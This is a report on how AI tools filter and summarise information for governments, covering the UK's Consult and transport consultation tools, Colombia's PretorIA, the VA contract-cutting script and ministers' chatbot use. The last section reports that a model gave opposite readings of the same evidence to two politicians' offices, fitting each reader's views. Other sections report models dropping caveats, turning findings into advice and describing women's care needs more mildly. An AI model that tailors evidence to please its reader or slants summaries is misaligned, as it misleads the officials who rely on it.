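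Addressing the objection about consent could make missed letters more likely. Asking every writer for permission would presumably reduce the number of letters scanned, and people in crisis may be the least likely to answer. Telling claimants that the scanner exists would have a much smaller downside, and it would let them phone instead of relying on a letter.

As with the journal messages, letters the system doesn't flag still go through the ordinary process. DWP describes the scanner as an additional service that replaces nothing, and caseworkers still handle every letter. A vulnerable person whose letter the scanner misses should therefore be no worse off than without it, unless staff come to assume that unflagged letters aren't urgent.

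### Colombia's Constitutional Court

Anyone in Colombia can ask a judge to protect a fundamental right, such as the right to health care, through a claim called a *tutela*. The judge must rule within ten days. Every ruling then goes to the Constitutional Court, which reviews a few and uses them to set precedents for other courts. In 2019 the Court received 620,242 cases, according to Saavedra and Upegui (2021), in *PretorIA and automating the processing of human rights cases*, a study for the Colombian research organisation Dejusticia. It issued 404 decisions on cases it had selected, about one for every 1,500 received. The number of cases selected was somewhat higher, because one decision can settle several cases, but the selection rate was still far below the US Supreme Court's 1.9%.

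The volume has since more than doubled. The Court received about 160 cases a day in its early years, 2,400 in 2019 and 5,000 in 2026, according to an article in Universidad del Rosario's science magazine (2026). Semana's *La escandalosa cifra de tutelas que llegan a diario a la Corte* (2026) reported that by August 2026 the Court's president, Paola Andrea Meneses, put the number at 5,600 a day and expected the Court to need until 2028 to catch up. Many of the cases concern health.

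Two justices, chosen by lot each month, form a Selection Chamber that decides which cases the Court will review. They look only at cases that reach them by one of three routes. The first is preselection. Law students in the justices' offices write short summaries of the facts, the earlier rulings and the legal issues, and a unit with one member from each of the nine offices supervises them. The unit or one of the two justices can then put a case forward. The second is a citizen's request, which anyone with an interest in a case can submit. The third, called insistence, applies to cases that the chamber has already excluded. A case that gets through by none of these routes returns to the archive of the court where it began, and the existing ruling stands.

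The Ombudsman, the Attorney General, the National Agency for Legal Defense of the State and any justice of the Court may insist on a case, which means asking the chamber to look at it again. Under the rules that Saavedra and Upegui describe, they had 15 calendar days to do so. The current rules, Corte Constitucional's *Acuerdo 01CC 25* (2025), keep the same list of authorities and let them choose whether to insist. A justice who insists on a case may not take part in the chamber's decision on it or handle the case if the chamber selects it. If the chamber's two justices cannot agree on a case, they leave it out, and nobody can appeal their decision.

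Insistence is a valuable safeguard because it lets people outside the chamber challenge an exclusion. But the Ombudsman can insist only on a case that somebody in the office knows about, and with thousands of exclusions a day, that will usually be a case whose losing party wrote in to ask. People who don't know about the procedure, or can't find a lawyer who does, are unlikely to benefit.

In the Pretelt scandal, Jorge Pretelt, then a justice of Colombia's Constitutional Court, was accused of accepting bribes to influence which cases it selected. At the time, a single article of the Court's rules governed selection. In 2015 the Court replaced it with five and set out criteria such as the novelty of the issue, the urgency of protecting a right and the fight against corruption. The current rules forbid justices and staff to influence a selection improperly and require anyone who learns of an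 attempt to report it. But the selection chamber still deliberates in secret. It has to state which criteria it used, without giving reasons for each case, so a litigant can't tell why it rejected a particular case.

### What PretorIA does today

The Court developed its AI system, PretorIA, to help with preselection. A group of companies and the Bogotá Chamber of Commerce paid for the project through the Universidad del Rosario, and a laboratory at the University of Buenos Aires built the software. The companies included banks and an oil producer, and some of them might well be involved in such cases. Saavedra and Upegui describe the arrangement as a kind of firewall, because the funders had no say in the details and the Court did not manage the money.

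In late 2020, shortly before its launch, PretorIA labelled rulings using rules written by court staff, not machine learning. Staff chose the categories and wrote rules for recognising each one from patterns of words. For example, a rule might apply a label if a ruling mentions a medicine and a refusal but not a later agreement to supply it. Staff could then search for rulings by label or by word, see which labels applied to each ruling, and compile statistics. PretorIA did not write prose summaries or predict how a case should end.

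Recent accounts conflict on whether PretorIA itself selects cases. Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice's *Colombia* (2026) calls it a "trained search engine" that processes about 4,500 cases a day, and states that people still review each case and make the selection by hand. In the Universidad del Rosario's article, Erick Rincón Cárdenas, dean of its law faculty, says that PretorIA selects the cases according to the judge's criteria, but adds that it only supports an administrative step and does not replace a judge's decision.

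The Oxford Institute's description of PretorIA is more convincing than the dean's. It fits the design that Saavedra and Upegui documented, and the Corte Constitucional treats selection as the responsibility of the chamber's two justices alone. The dean may have been speaking loosely about preselection. In 2026, PretorIA most likely labels and retrieves cases while people choose among them. It is less clear how much those people rely on the labels, or whether "trained" means that the Court has since replaced the hand-written rules with machine learning.

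Some of the confusion comes from Prometea, the Argentine system that inspired PretorIA. Using documents and interviews, Saavedra and Upegui found that the Court tried Prometea in a short proof of concept, which ended in January 2019, and then had a different system built. The Oxford Institute of Technology and Justice, however, also states that the Court uses Prometea, and that the system identifies relevant cases with 96% accuracy and has cut the time for selecting urgent cases from 96 days to two minutes. Saavedra and Upegui also found that publicity had repeatedly made the project sound more advanced than it was. One Argentine announcement, about analysing 2,016 rulings in two minutes and picking out the 32 most urgent, seems to have described the proof of concept.

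Prometea's 96% is therefore not evidence of how well PretorIA works. To test PretorIA, the Court's staff labelled about 2,500 rulings by hand and compared their labels with the system's, and they planned to repeat the exercise with new rulings at intervals. This is a much better test than DWP's, which used 15 synthetic documents per theme, because it uses real rulings and would show which labels the system fails to apply. Saavedra and Upegui's account of the test does not include an error rate. They suggested checking whether PretorIA saves the Court time by measuring whether students write their summaries faster with it.

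Staff who search by label will miss rulings that describe the problem in unusual words and rulings whose problem has no label. They will find these only if somebody reads the file or a citizen makes a request. The manual review is therefore important, but it can hardly be thorough at 5,600 cases a day. At ten minutes each, the cases would take more than 930 hours a day, which is full-time work for about 120 people.

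### Contracts at Veterans Affairs

Being picked out by the first three systems generally helps the person concerned, but an AI tool at the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which provides health care and benefits to veterans, picked out contracts to cancel. Sahil Lavingia, an engineer with President Donald Trump's cost-cutting team, the Department of Government Efficiency, wrote the tool in early 2025. ProPublica, an American investigative news organisation, obtained the code and reported on it in June 2025.

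The program used a general-purpose language model to assess from the text of each contract whether the contract was "munchable", meaning that the VA could do without it. The model's instructions were to spare contracts that directly supported patient care, and to mark as munchable those for diversity programmes or for work that the VA's own employees could easily do. A contract seldom contains the information needed to judge whether employees could do the work. For example, whether they could take over the maintenance of a scanner depends on who works at the hospital and what skills they have.

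The program also gave the model only the first 10,000 characters of each contract, which is three or four pages. Government contracts often open with standard forms, so the description of the work may come later. In those cases, the model had to judge a service it had barely read about.

The program also valued about 1,100 contracts at $34 million each, or more than $37 billion in total, though some were worth only thousands of dollars. Sorting the results by value would have shown the same figure over a thousand times, so even a quick check should have caught the mistake. The federal government also lists contract values in a public database, so there was no need for a language model to work them out.

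The program flagged more than 2,000 contracts. Corrections to the prompt, the model's written instructions, only made the program flag more. Such changes can catch contracts it missed, but they do not remove wrong flags, and a wrong flag could end a service that patients needed. If the VA compared the program's judgements with those of experienced contract staff before using them, it has not published the results.

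The department replied that staff reviewed the flags. Lavingia told ProPublica that other people checked the list, and that nobody should just run the code and follow its output. If staff read each contract properly, many of the program's errors may have done no harm. But a reviewer who starts from a summary of the first few pages and a price of $34 million has a false impression of the contract, and has to notice that before correcting it.

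How often the flags led to cancellations is unknown. ProPublica identified at least two dozen contracts on the list that the VA had cancelled, including one for maintaining a gene-sequencing device used in cancer research. Staff might have cancelled some of these anyway. The most useful figure would be the share of flags that staff rejected, because a high share, such as nine in ten, would show that their review was a real check on the program. A share near zero would mean either that the program was far better than its errors suggest or that the review was a formality.

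### Does anyone read what the system leaves out?

Staff at the UK Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) are supposed to read every journal message and letter, whether or not the filters flag it. If the filters miss an urgent one, a caseworker can still catch the mistake, but only after a delay, and even a few days may be too long for someone who is thinking about suicide.

Colombia's position is less secure. If the Oxford Institute's account is right, somebody looks at every case, but usually that person is a student or a member of the preselection unit. The two justices never see those cases unless a citizen's request brings them forward. If the first reader misses something important and nobody asks for another look, the file goes back to the archive permanently. The claimant has at least had a ruling from one judge, and often from two. The Court may lose more, because it can't correct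 a widespread problem it never hears about.

It isn't known whether anyone at the VA read the unflagged contracts as part of the review. If nobody did, that probably did little harm to patients, because a contract that the program overlooked stayed in force, at worst wasting money. It mattered much more whether staff read the flagged contracts past the first 10,000 characters.

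## What happens to public comments when AI sorts them into themes?

A minister who asks the public about a proposed law wants to know what thousands of people said as a whole. The UK government runs about 600 public consultations a year, some with more than 100,000 responses, according to *Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025). Officials usually summarise the comments on each question as a list of themes with a count for each. AI systems now do much of this work. They first make the list of themes, then assign each comment to the themes it mentions, a step evaluators call mapping.

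Choosing the list of themes has more influence over the agenda than sorting comments into them. Suppose 2,000 people comment on a plan to license cosmetic clinics, and 120 of them say that the nearest licensed clinic would be too far away. If "travel distance" is on the list and the system misses a quarter of these comments, the report will show 90 instead of 120, and the minister will still learn of the problem. If the theme isn't on the list, the 120 comments will end up under "cost" or "other", and distance won't appear in the report, however accurately the system sorts the comments.

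The list of themes also affects which concern ranks first. If 300 people mention safety and 200 mention cost, safety ranks first. But if the list splits safety into infection, untrained staff and poor aftercare, with 100 comments each, cost ranks first, even though the comments are the same.

### Consult's first live test

Consult, a tool built by a UK government team called the Incubator for AI, had its first live test on a Scottish Government consultation about regulating non-surgical cosmetic procedures, such as lip fillers. The consultation received about 2,000 responses. Consult generated a list of themes for each of six questions, and four officials revised the lists over several rounds. A language model then matched the comments to the themes, and six reviewers who could see Consult's labels checked every comment.

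Makinson and colleagues calculated an F1 score for each comment, and the average was 0.76. If Consult gives a comment one theme and the reviewer adds a second, for example, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Reviewers left the labels unchanged for 60% of responses, and their corrections made little difference to most rankings. Themes moved by about one place on average, though on two questions a single theme moved five places. On another question the top two themes swapped places. Consult counted 318 mentions of one and 277 of the other, while the reviewers counted 250 and 329.

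In its announcement, *Government-built Humphrey AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time*, the technology ministry (DSIT) called the results nearly identical to those of officials. That description is reasonable for the rankings as a whole, but not for the people who raised the concern that moved five places.

The more serious problem was with comments that fitted no theme. The label for these was "Other", which Consult used 47 times and reviewers used 793 times. In about a third of the cases where reviewers added it, they also removed the label "No Reason Given", so Consult had missed a reason that a reviewer could see. Not all 793 uses point to a missing theme, because reviewers also used "Other" for general disapproval and sometimes overlooked a theme that was on the list. Even so, Consult was clearly poor at signalling that its list was incomplete.

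Most of the missing themes had been on a longer list that Consult produced before condensing it. The officials later thought they should have trusted the original themes more and changed them less. They had found the revision exhausting, partly because they could not edit the list after signing it off. They also had good reasons to make changes. They split a theme covering all protected characteristics into one for each characteristic, presumably because the policy might affect each group differently. Since Consult and the four officials both shaped the final list, it would be hard to say which of them had left out a particular concern.

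### How often do people agree with each other?

Consult's F1 score of 0.76 is hard to interpret without knowing how closely two people would agree. In an earlier evaluation of Consult, two human reviewers scored 0.81 against each other and chose identical themes for 62% of responses. Consult's score is only slightly below theirs, although the comparison is rough because the two scores come from different consultations.

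Consult's next large test was the Independent Water Commission's review of the water industry in England and Wales. According to the UK government's *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers' money and delivers greater government efficiency*, Consult sorted more than 50,000 responses in about two hours for £240, and experts spent 22 hours checking the results. Consult agreed with one or both of two expert groups almost 83% of the time, while the groups agreed with each other 55% of the time.

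These two percentages measure different things, because Consult could match either of two human groups, while each group could match only the other. A fairer comparison uses Consult's average agreement with a single group, which was between about 60% and 69% if agreeing means choosing exactly the same themes. The groups differed on 45% of responses, and on those Consult could match at most one of them. To reach 83% overall, it must have matched both groups on at least 38% of responses, and it can't have matched both on more than the 55% where they agreed with each other. Its lead over the groups' 55% agreement is therefore 5 to 14 points rather than 28. The F1 scores in the same release support this smaller lead. Consult scored 0.79 and 0.82 against the two groups, which scored 0.74 against each other.

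The Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025) was much larger, with 125 people reviewing 87,738 responses to a consultation on disability benefits. Consult scored 0.816 for agreement with a single reviewer, and pairs of reviewers scored 0.710 for agreement with each other. But all the reviewers started from Consult's labels and corrected them separately. If two reviewers independently change the labels on 27% of responses, each will agree with Consult on 73%, but they may agree with each other on little more than 53%. This could happen even if every correction were justified and each reviewer only overlooked mistakes that the other caught. Consult's higher score is therefore weak evidence that it labels responses as well as a human reviewer does.

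The two scores also came from different phases, and experts gave further feedback on the themes in between. A separate set of responses, sent through a campaign website, shows how much a change of phase can matter. In the first phase, Consult scored 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In the second phase, with one reviewer, it scored about 0.86.

### When reviewers see the AI's answer first

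The UK's Department for Transport has tested a tool it built with the Alan Turing Institute. The tool runs a language model over the comments several times in different orders and merges the resulting themes. It then assigns a theme to a comment only if most of its models agree. Repetition removes random errors but not those that recur every time. CU Anschutz's *AI-Assisted Thematic Analysis in a Quality Improvement Evaluation* describes a study of interviews in which AI produced four sound themes and two that subtly misrepresented what people had said, even though they came up consistently.

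The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) compares the tool with people in two ways. In the blind test, people made lists of themes and mapped comments to them without seeing the tool's output. In the live test, staff on real consultations started from that output and changed what they disagreed with.

| Measure | People worked blind | People saw the tool's output first |
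|---|---|---|
| Theme list: recall | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Theme list: precision | 0.50 | 0.91 |
| Mapping: recall | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Mapping: precision | 0.71 | 0.96 |
| Mapping: F1 | 0.75 | 0.93 |

The tool found 75% of the themes that people had identified independently, and 90% of the themes on lists that staff approved after seeing its suggestions. Anchoring, the tendency to stay close to the first answer one sees, could explain the gap. A tired official is likely to keep a plausible theme that the tool suggests, and may not look hard for themes it missed.

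However, the tests differed in several other ways. Most of the blind data came from paid online workers, while the live data came from real consultations. In the blind test, a language model judged whether two themes matched, and its judgements were imperfect, with an F1 of about 0.8. People who start from scratch may also divide the same comments into broader or narrower themes, which makes matching harder without either list being wrong. The tool also improved between consultations. In the two that used newer models, staff added no main themes, so recall was 100%.

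One consultation, on a national transport strategy, appears in both tests. The tool's recall averaged 0.75 on three of the consultation's questions in the blind test and was 0.84 on 19 questions in the live test. Comparing only these results removes some of the other differences between the tests and reduces the gap from 15 points to 9. Anchoring may explain much of the remaining gap, but three questions are too few to be confident.

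In mapping, precision rose far more than recall when people could see the tool's labels. People working without seeing them had not assigned 29% of the labels the tool gave an average comment, but people who saw them rejected only about 4%. Either the first group missed themes that were there, or the second group accepted doubtful labels because they were already on the screen. No question appears in both mapping tests, so the evaluation can't show which explanation is right.

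Agreement scores are a further hint of anchoring. The scores use Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. On one question, the department's researchers labelled 50 comments separately without the tool's help. They scored 0.77 against each other, and the tool scored 0.60 against them. On a survey of Kharkiv residents, where staff had corrected the tool's labels, the tool scored 0.92 and people scored 0.75 against each other. Anchoring would produce this pattern. But on eight questions that paid workers labelled blind, the tool agreed with them slightly more than they agreed with each other, so it can match ordinary human labelling without anchoring.

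The blind figures are the better guide to what the tool can do alone, because the live figures mainly measure how much of its draft staff chose to change. To find out how much of the gap is due to anchoring, the department could give the same comments to two randomly chosen groups of staff and show only one group the tool's list. It could also have two teams list the themes separately by hand. The second team might also find only 75% of the first team's themes. The Department for Transport found no study that had made this comparison, so there is no human benchmark for listing themes, the step with more influence over the agenda.

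### Concerns that few people raise

The best argument for these tools is that they process every response. People analysing a large consultation sometimes read only a sample, and the department's guidance recommends making the theme list from 100 to 200 responses. The department's consultation on booking driving tests received an average of 25,600 responses per question. A concern that 50 people raised would have had about a 25% chance of appearing in a sample of 150. The tool also saves an estimated 50% to 70% of the cost of a medium-sized consultation, and staff could spend some of the savings on reading comments closely.

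The department's tool searches separately for rare themes, which the department calls "golden insights". Only a few people may raise such a theme, but it could matter a great deal for policy, for example by revealing a loophole that nobody in the department had noticed. In the live test, the tool's recall for these was 90%, the same as for main themes. This figure is much less informative than it looks, because staff can add a rare theme that the tool missed only if they come across it in the sample they read. If three people out of 25,600 raise a point and staff read 120 responses, they have about a 1 in 70 chance of seeing it.

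Finding rare themes also doesn't ensure that anyone acts on them. The driving test consultation produced about 64 rare themes per question, on top of 16 main themes, and someone still has to choose the few that a minister will hear about.

The department's analysts simulated 200,000 consultations with different numbers of themes and responses, and used the results to build a calculator for how many responses staff should read. By this calculator, if there are 5,000 responses and 15 main themes, each mentioned by at least 5% of people, staff need to read 120 responses to be about 95% sure of seeing every theme at least once. A simple probability calculation gives about 110. Staff start with the calculator's number and read more if they keep finding themes that the AI tool missed.

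The result depends heavily on the 5% assumption, as the Department for Transport acknowledges. If 50 out of 5,000 people (1%) raise a concern, there is a 30% chance that it won't appear among the 120. If only five people raise it, the chance is 89%. The method helps ensure that common themes aren't missed, but the department relies on the tool to find rarer ones.

The Consult evaluations also pay less attention to rare themes. The ranking test on the disability benefits consultation left out any theme with fewer than 5% of responses, because small changes in count can move such themes many places in the ranking. Reviewers judged that 4.5% of responses made a point that wasn't on the list of themes, which suggests a more complete list than in Scotland. But only reviewers, not Consult, could label a comment "None of the above", so missing themes were found only where a person read the comment.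 The Scottish reviewers wanted to stop checking every response, and a department that did so would find fewer of these gaps. Consult has now supported 38 live consultations in 10 departments, and the UK government's *Innovation and prototyping* sets out a plan to offer it to all central departments from 2027.

Even when the AI lists a theme, readers may not see it. The Independent Water Commission (2025) published only the top five themes for questions that Consult had analysed. On one question, 361 people explained what they wanted most from the water system, and the fifth theme had 9% of responses, or about 32 people. A concern that 25 people shared would not have appeared. A theme ranked five places too low by mistake would always be left off a top-five list.

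Policy experts at the Commission individually read the long submissions that water companies, regulators and charities had sent in their own formats. This makes sense for technical evidence, but it means that a person read an unusual point if it came from a water company, while the same point from a customer might only have been counted.

### Whose views get lost?

A language model might misread some groups more than others, such as people writing in a second language. The Department for Transport tested this with 3,612 answers from about 1,200 paid online workers who had given their age, disability status, education, ethnicity, gender and main language. These characteristics explained almost none of the variation in how well the tool's assignment of answers to themes matched that of human reviewers. Scores were about one point lower for people whose main language wasn't English, but this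 difference could be due to chance.

This result is reassuring about mapping, but only for people like those in the sample. They were online workers, who need reasonable English and some computer skills, and only 11 were aged 70 or over and 7 had no formal qualifications. The test also did not cover the theme list. A system could map everyone's comments equally well to a list that left out what disabled people cared about most.

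The disability benefits evaluation came closer to testing the list. Reviewers chose "None of the above" for 4.41% of responses from people with a disability or health condition and 4.39% of responses from people without one. If the list had missed disabled people's concerns, the first figure should have been noticeably higher. Other consultations could copy this simple check, though it can't reveal a concern that reviewers assigned to a theme that didn't quite fit.

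How well an AI summary represents someone's opinion may depend more on how uncommon the opinion is than on which group the person belongs to. For *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), researchers asked participants whether they held a minority view, then had several language models summarise 1,000 opinions at a time. Every model represented minority opinions less well than other opinions. The researchers attributed this, at least on a question about tariffs, to how few participants held minority views. A person with one page to fill would also tend to leave out rare views, so the result doesn't show that models are worse than people. Still, a model can process every comment without representing every view. One possible remedy is a selection rule that gives each opinion space in proportion to the number of people who hold it.

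### Canada's AI strategy

In October 2025, Canada's industry department, Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), asked the public what should be in a new national AI strategy. More than 11,300 people and organisations sent about 64,600 answers to 26 questions. According to ISED's *Engagements on Canada's Next AI Strategy* (2026), language models from four companies helped sort the answers into themes and subthemes, and staff checked and refined the results. ISED reported "at least a 90% success rate" in categorising responses but did not explain how it defined success. It also used the system to search for "meaningful minority opinions", but the summary doesn't identify any that the search found.

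ISED used the same approach on 32 reports from an expert task force. *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist, 2026) compares these reports with the official summary and argues that disagreements had largely disappeared. For example, the experts all thought public trust was important, but some wanted regulation quickly and others warned that broad rules would slow adoption and hurt Canadian companies. The summary presented trust as an agreed goal. This is a general weakness of themes because they group comments by subject, so people who want more regulation and people who want less can both count towards "trust and regulation". The UK transport tool has an option to make separate lists for supporters and opponents of a proposal, which reduces this problem.

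It isn't clear how much of the softening AI caused. Geist asked two chatbots to summarise the reports and to find disagreements, which would tend to bring out more disagreement. People at ISED had also edited the official text, and civil servants were writing bland summaries long before language models existed. ISED did report that the public was divided between optimism and scepticism about AI.

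Scassa, in *Canada's AI Strategy Consultation*, found a similar loss within the official summary. Its early pages describe calls for "meaningful regulation", strict penalties and liability laws. The conclusion keeps strict liability as a security measure, but is otherwise mostly about regulatory clarity, certification standards and audits. A minister who read only the conclusion would get a milder version of what people had asked for. Scassa also pointed out that outsiders could make such criticisms because ISED had published the original comments and expert reports along with its summary.

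The summary gave no numbers for its themes, so journalists counted keywords in the published comments. BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation* reports that words related to economic benefits appeared in 35.6% of entries and words related to harms in 34.6%. Keyword counts are crude, since a person who writes "ethics" may be worried about it or may think the worry is exaggerated. But readers of the official summary could not have known that the two groups of words appeared almost equally often. When BetaKit asked how the government had weighted the responses, the minister's office did not answer and referred it to the summary and the data.

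## What do AI briefings leave out or change for ministers and executives?

Ministers and executives also use AI to shorten their own papers, or to think through a problem before anyone has written about it. Outsiders can sometimes compare the summary of a public consultation with the original comments, but they usually can't read a leader's private chats with AI. Most of what the public knows about these uses therefore comes from interviews, leaks and freedom of information requests.

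### What leaders ask chatbots

Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, told the newspaper *Die Zeit* that he often uses AI chatbots, particularly Anthropic's Claude, for one or two hours a day to structure his thoughts. He gives the chatbot unsorted ideas, asks it to structure them and add two or three more, thinks about the reply and tries again, usually four or five times. AlgorithmWatch, a research and advocacy group in Germany and Switzerland, asked for his official prompts. Its *Could AI Chatbots influence a Government's Decisions?* reports that the ministry replied that he had not used chatbots in his capacity as digital minister.

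Both statements can be true only if those hours of thinking fall outside his job, which is hard to believe. Asking a chatbot for two or three more ideas gives it some positive agenda power, because it can put an option before the minister that no official has proposed. Asking it for a structure also affects which of his own ideas become headings and which become minor points.

Other governments also describe their use of AI narrowly. Irish departments say that civil servants may use certain AI tools, but not to generate answers to members of parliament or the media (Hosford, 2026, *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*). This rule wouldn't stop an official from reading an AI summary before writing the answer.

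The UK's technology ministry, DSIT, refused in February 2025 to release the full ChatGPT history of Peter Kyle, then technology secretary. A month later it released the seven questions he had asked as secretary of state, with the answers, in *Plain text copy of Peter Kyle's ChatGPT history* (2025). Two were about which podcasts he should appear on, two about the meaning of "digital inclusion", and two asked for simple explanations of antimatter and quantum physics. Only one, which asked why small and medium-sized British businesses were so slow to adopt AI, was about a policy problem.

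When Kyle asked ChatGPT why firms were slow to adopt AI, it gave a numbered list of ten causes, from limited awareness to short-term focus. It gave no figures or sources and didn't indicate which causes mattered most, but a busy reader could easily mistake the numbering for a ranking. Its five suggested remedies would all promote adoption, and none would help find out whether some firms had good reasons to wait. The answer also kept the question's assumption that adoption was slow, without giving an adoption rate. A civil servant might have written a similar list, though an official paper would normally cite its sources.

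US President Donald Trump spent hours asking Grok, Elon Musk's chatbot, questions during a December 2025 meeting with Musk, according to an official cited in *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report* (Cortellessa, 2026). One question was how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. In a letter demanding that the White House keep its AI records, House Judiciary Committee Democrats (2026) cite press reports that Grok called Maduro a "deeply unpopular dictator" whose fall many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. US forces captured Maduro a few weeks later. *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (The Korea Times, 2026) notes that there is no evidence that the chatbot determined the operation.

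Grok's reported answer about Maduro's popularity may well have been accurate, but the decision to send troops also depends on the law, the likely casualties and who would govern afterwards. Without the full record, outsiders can't tell whether Trump also asked Grok about these or heard about them from advisers.

### The rise and closure of Redbox

British ministers receive their papers in red boxes. Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, promoted a trial of "AI red boxes" in which AI would summarise and compile official documents, according to ITPro's *UK Government starts to recruit Incubator for AI team*. The Incubator for AI, which also built Consult, developed Redbox, a tool that let civil servants use models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to summarise and redraft documents. DSIT's *Redbox*, the public record of the tool, lists 2,000 users in the Cabinet Office, DSIT and the prime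 minister's office in February 2025, when it processed 7,000 documents. By that summer, according to AlgorithmWatch, it had more than 6,000 users and handled 30,000 messages a week, about five per user.

The Incubator announced on its *Insights* page in October 2025 that it was closing Redbox. The government had already bought Microsoft packages with similar tools, according to Neowin's *UK government says AI has been successful so far*. So the closure means that more civil servants now use commercial products to prepare briefings with AI, not that they stopped using AI for briefings.

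Redbox converted each document to plain text before passing it to a model, and DSIT warned that this might lose pictures, headings, tables and footnotes. Officials often put caveats in footnotes. If they mentioned only in a footnote that a pilot scheme had just 40 participants, an accurate summary of the remaining text could still give the minister too much confidence in the scheme.

DSIT left users to check the answers, and each answer carried a note that models make mistakes. As with other filters, users could check what a summary included much more easily than what it left out.

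### Tools for executives

Executives can now have AI sort their email and prepare a daily brief, and some software for board meetings summarises the papers that directors receive. When Microsoft announced inbox ranking for its Copilot assistant in 2024, it said the ranking would use the content of messages, whom the user reports to and which threads the user had answered. OpenAI's Pulse, introduced in September 2025, does research overnight and presents a short set of updates in the morning, based on past chats and, if the user allows it, email and calendar.

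Ranking email by reporting lines and past replies probably works well for routine business, but it favours people the executive already deals with. The first warning of a dangerous fault may come from a junior engineer who has never written to the chief executive. A daily brief based on past chats has a similar weakness, because it starts from subjects the executive has already thought about.

There seems to be little public evidence of how much executives rely on these tools. IBTimes UK's *'ChatGPT Told Him Who To Hire And Fire'* (2026) describes employees who learned from a shared account that their boss was consulting ChatGPT about staffing, but one anecdote can't show how common this is. Licence sales are also weak evidence, since a company can buy an assistant for every employee even if the chief executive never reads its morning brief.

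### Caveats that disappear

AI-assisted briefings sometimes contain false claims, which are easier to notice than missing caveats. The House Democrats' letter cites a CNN report that the US military prepared to intercept a Chinese ship after an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Officials then found that the intelligence report's author had relied on a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo.

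Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization Bias in Large Language Model Summarization of Scientific Research*, measured how often caveats disappear. They collected 4,900 summaries, written by ten language models, of 200 abstracts and 100 full articles from leading science and medical journals. They looked for three ways a summary can broaden a conclusion. It may drop a quantity, so that "most patients in the trial" becomes "patients". It may turn a past result into a general rule, so that a drug that "reduced" pain now "reduces" it. Or it may turn a finding into advice.

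Of the 100 medical abstracts, 20 contained a broad conclusion of this kind, compared with 65 of ChatGPT-4o's summaries of them. When the prompt also told ChatGPT-4o to avoid inaccuracies, the number rose to 80. Across the models, this instruction nearly doubled the odds of a broad conclusion, so an official who asks for an accurate summary may get a less careful one. Summaries by the three Claude models showed no significant difference from the original abstracts.

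For the full articles, Peters and Chin-Yee also had summaries by medical experts from *NEJM Journal Watch*, a digest for doctors. The table compares the odds of a broad conclusion in each kind of summary with the odds in the original article.

| Who or what wrote the summary | Odds compared with the original article |
|---|---|
| Medical experts | 1.3 times (could be chance) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 2.8 times |
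| ChatGPT-4, in three tests | 4.5 to 9 times |
| ChatGPT-4o | 24 times |
| DeepSeek | 41 times |

Taken together, the models' odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times the experts' (95% confidence interval 3.06 to 7.70). Peters and Chin-Yee describe this as "nearly five times more likely", but odds ratios exaggerate differences in likelihood when the outcome is common. For example, if 20% of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that about 55% of the models' summaries had one, which is less than three times the experts' share.

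The comparison also included only models from OpenAI and DeepSeek. The Claude models, which did best on the abstracts, might have come much closer to the experts. Medical experts writing for other doctors are a demanding standard, and an official summarising a study late at night in an unfamiliar field might do worse than those experts did.

A broader conclusion can still be true, as a drug that reduced pain in a good trial probably does reduce pain. Peters and Chin-Yee tested whether summaries were faithful to the original, not whether the broader claims were true. The most serious change for a minister is when a summary turns a finding into advice. Suppose a study reports that people on a training scheme found work sooner, and the summary says the government should expand the scheme. The model is then recommending a decision, not just selecting information, and the minister may believe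 the recommendation came from the researchers.

Peters and Chin-Yee ran their last tests in March 2025, and companies have since released much more capable models. These may summarize more accurately, but a department shouldn't assume so, because the newer models in this study tended to do worse than the older ones. The large differences between companies' models suggest that the problem depends on training and that developers could reduce it.

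Caveats can get lost as a paper moves up an organisation, which Hill calls qualification attrition. If a study goes through three AI summaries, and each has a one in four chance of dropping an important caveat, the caveat has only a 42% chance of reaching a minister.

### The same record with a different emphasis

A summary can also mislead by using different words for the same facts. *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care* (Rickman, 2025) tested this with real records of older people receiving care from a London council. Rickman paired each record with a copy that differed only in the person's gender, so that "Mrs Smith" became "Mr Smith", and left out records that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy. Four models summarised both versions in each of the 617 pairs at six length settings, producing 29,616 summaries.

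Google's Gemma produced the largest differences between summaries of men's and women's records. Its summaries of men's records included more about physical and mental health and described conditions more directly, while its summaries of women's records more often played down their needs. *Sex and gender in digital mental health* describes one example in which the man's summary kept objective language about cognitive decline and fracture risk, while the woman's referred to emotional sensitivity and anxiety. Meta's Llama 3 showed no significant differences on any measure. Two older models, T5 and BART, showed some.

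Councils allocate care according to need, so a manager who saw only Gemma's summaries might give a woman less help than a man with the same record. Rickman did not test whether managers do this. A manager would be unlikely to notice the difference without comparing the two summaries, because each might look reasonable on its own.

The models in this study were small and dated from 2024 or earlier, so the result for Gemma is weak evidence about the assistants that ministers use today. The contrast with Llama 3 is more useful because it shows that two models of similar size and age can differ greatly on the same records. This gives some empirical support to Carvao and colleagues' argument that changing vendors can change what an agency notices.

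Rickman did not compare the models with social workers, who might also describe men and women differently. The study cites research in which language models summarised health records better than people did. Care records can span decades, and nobody has time to read them in full before an assessment. The alternative to an imperfect AI summary may be a person who reads only the last few pages and misses a serious fall eight years earlier.

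### Answers that fit the reader

AlgorithmWatch tested whether a model's assessment of evidence changes with the intended reader. In the prompt, an imaginary policy analyst had to answer two emails before a parliamentary hearing on AI regulation. One came from the office of Saskia Esken, a centre-left politician, and the other from the office of Friedrich Merz, the centre-right politician who is now Germany's chancellor. Both offices asked what the evidence most strongly supported and said they wanted to acknowledge uncertainties. The model described the evidence as favouring strong regulation in its reply to Esken's office, and as favouring caution about sweeping regulation in its reply to Merz's office. It rated its confidence as medium in both replies.

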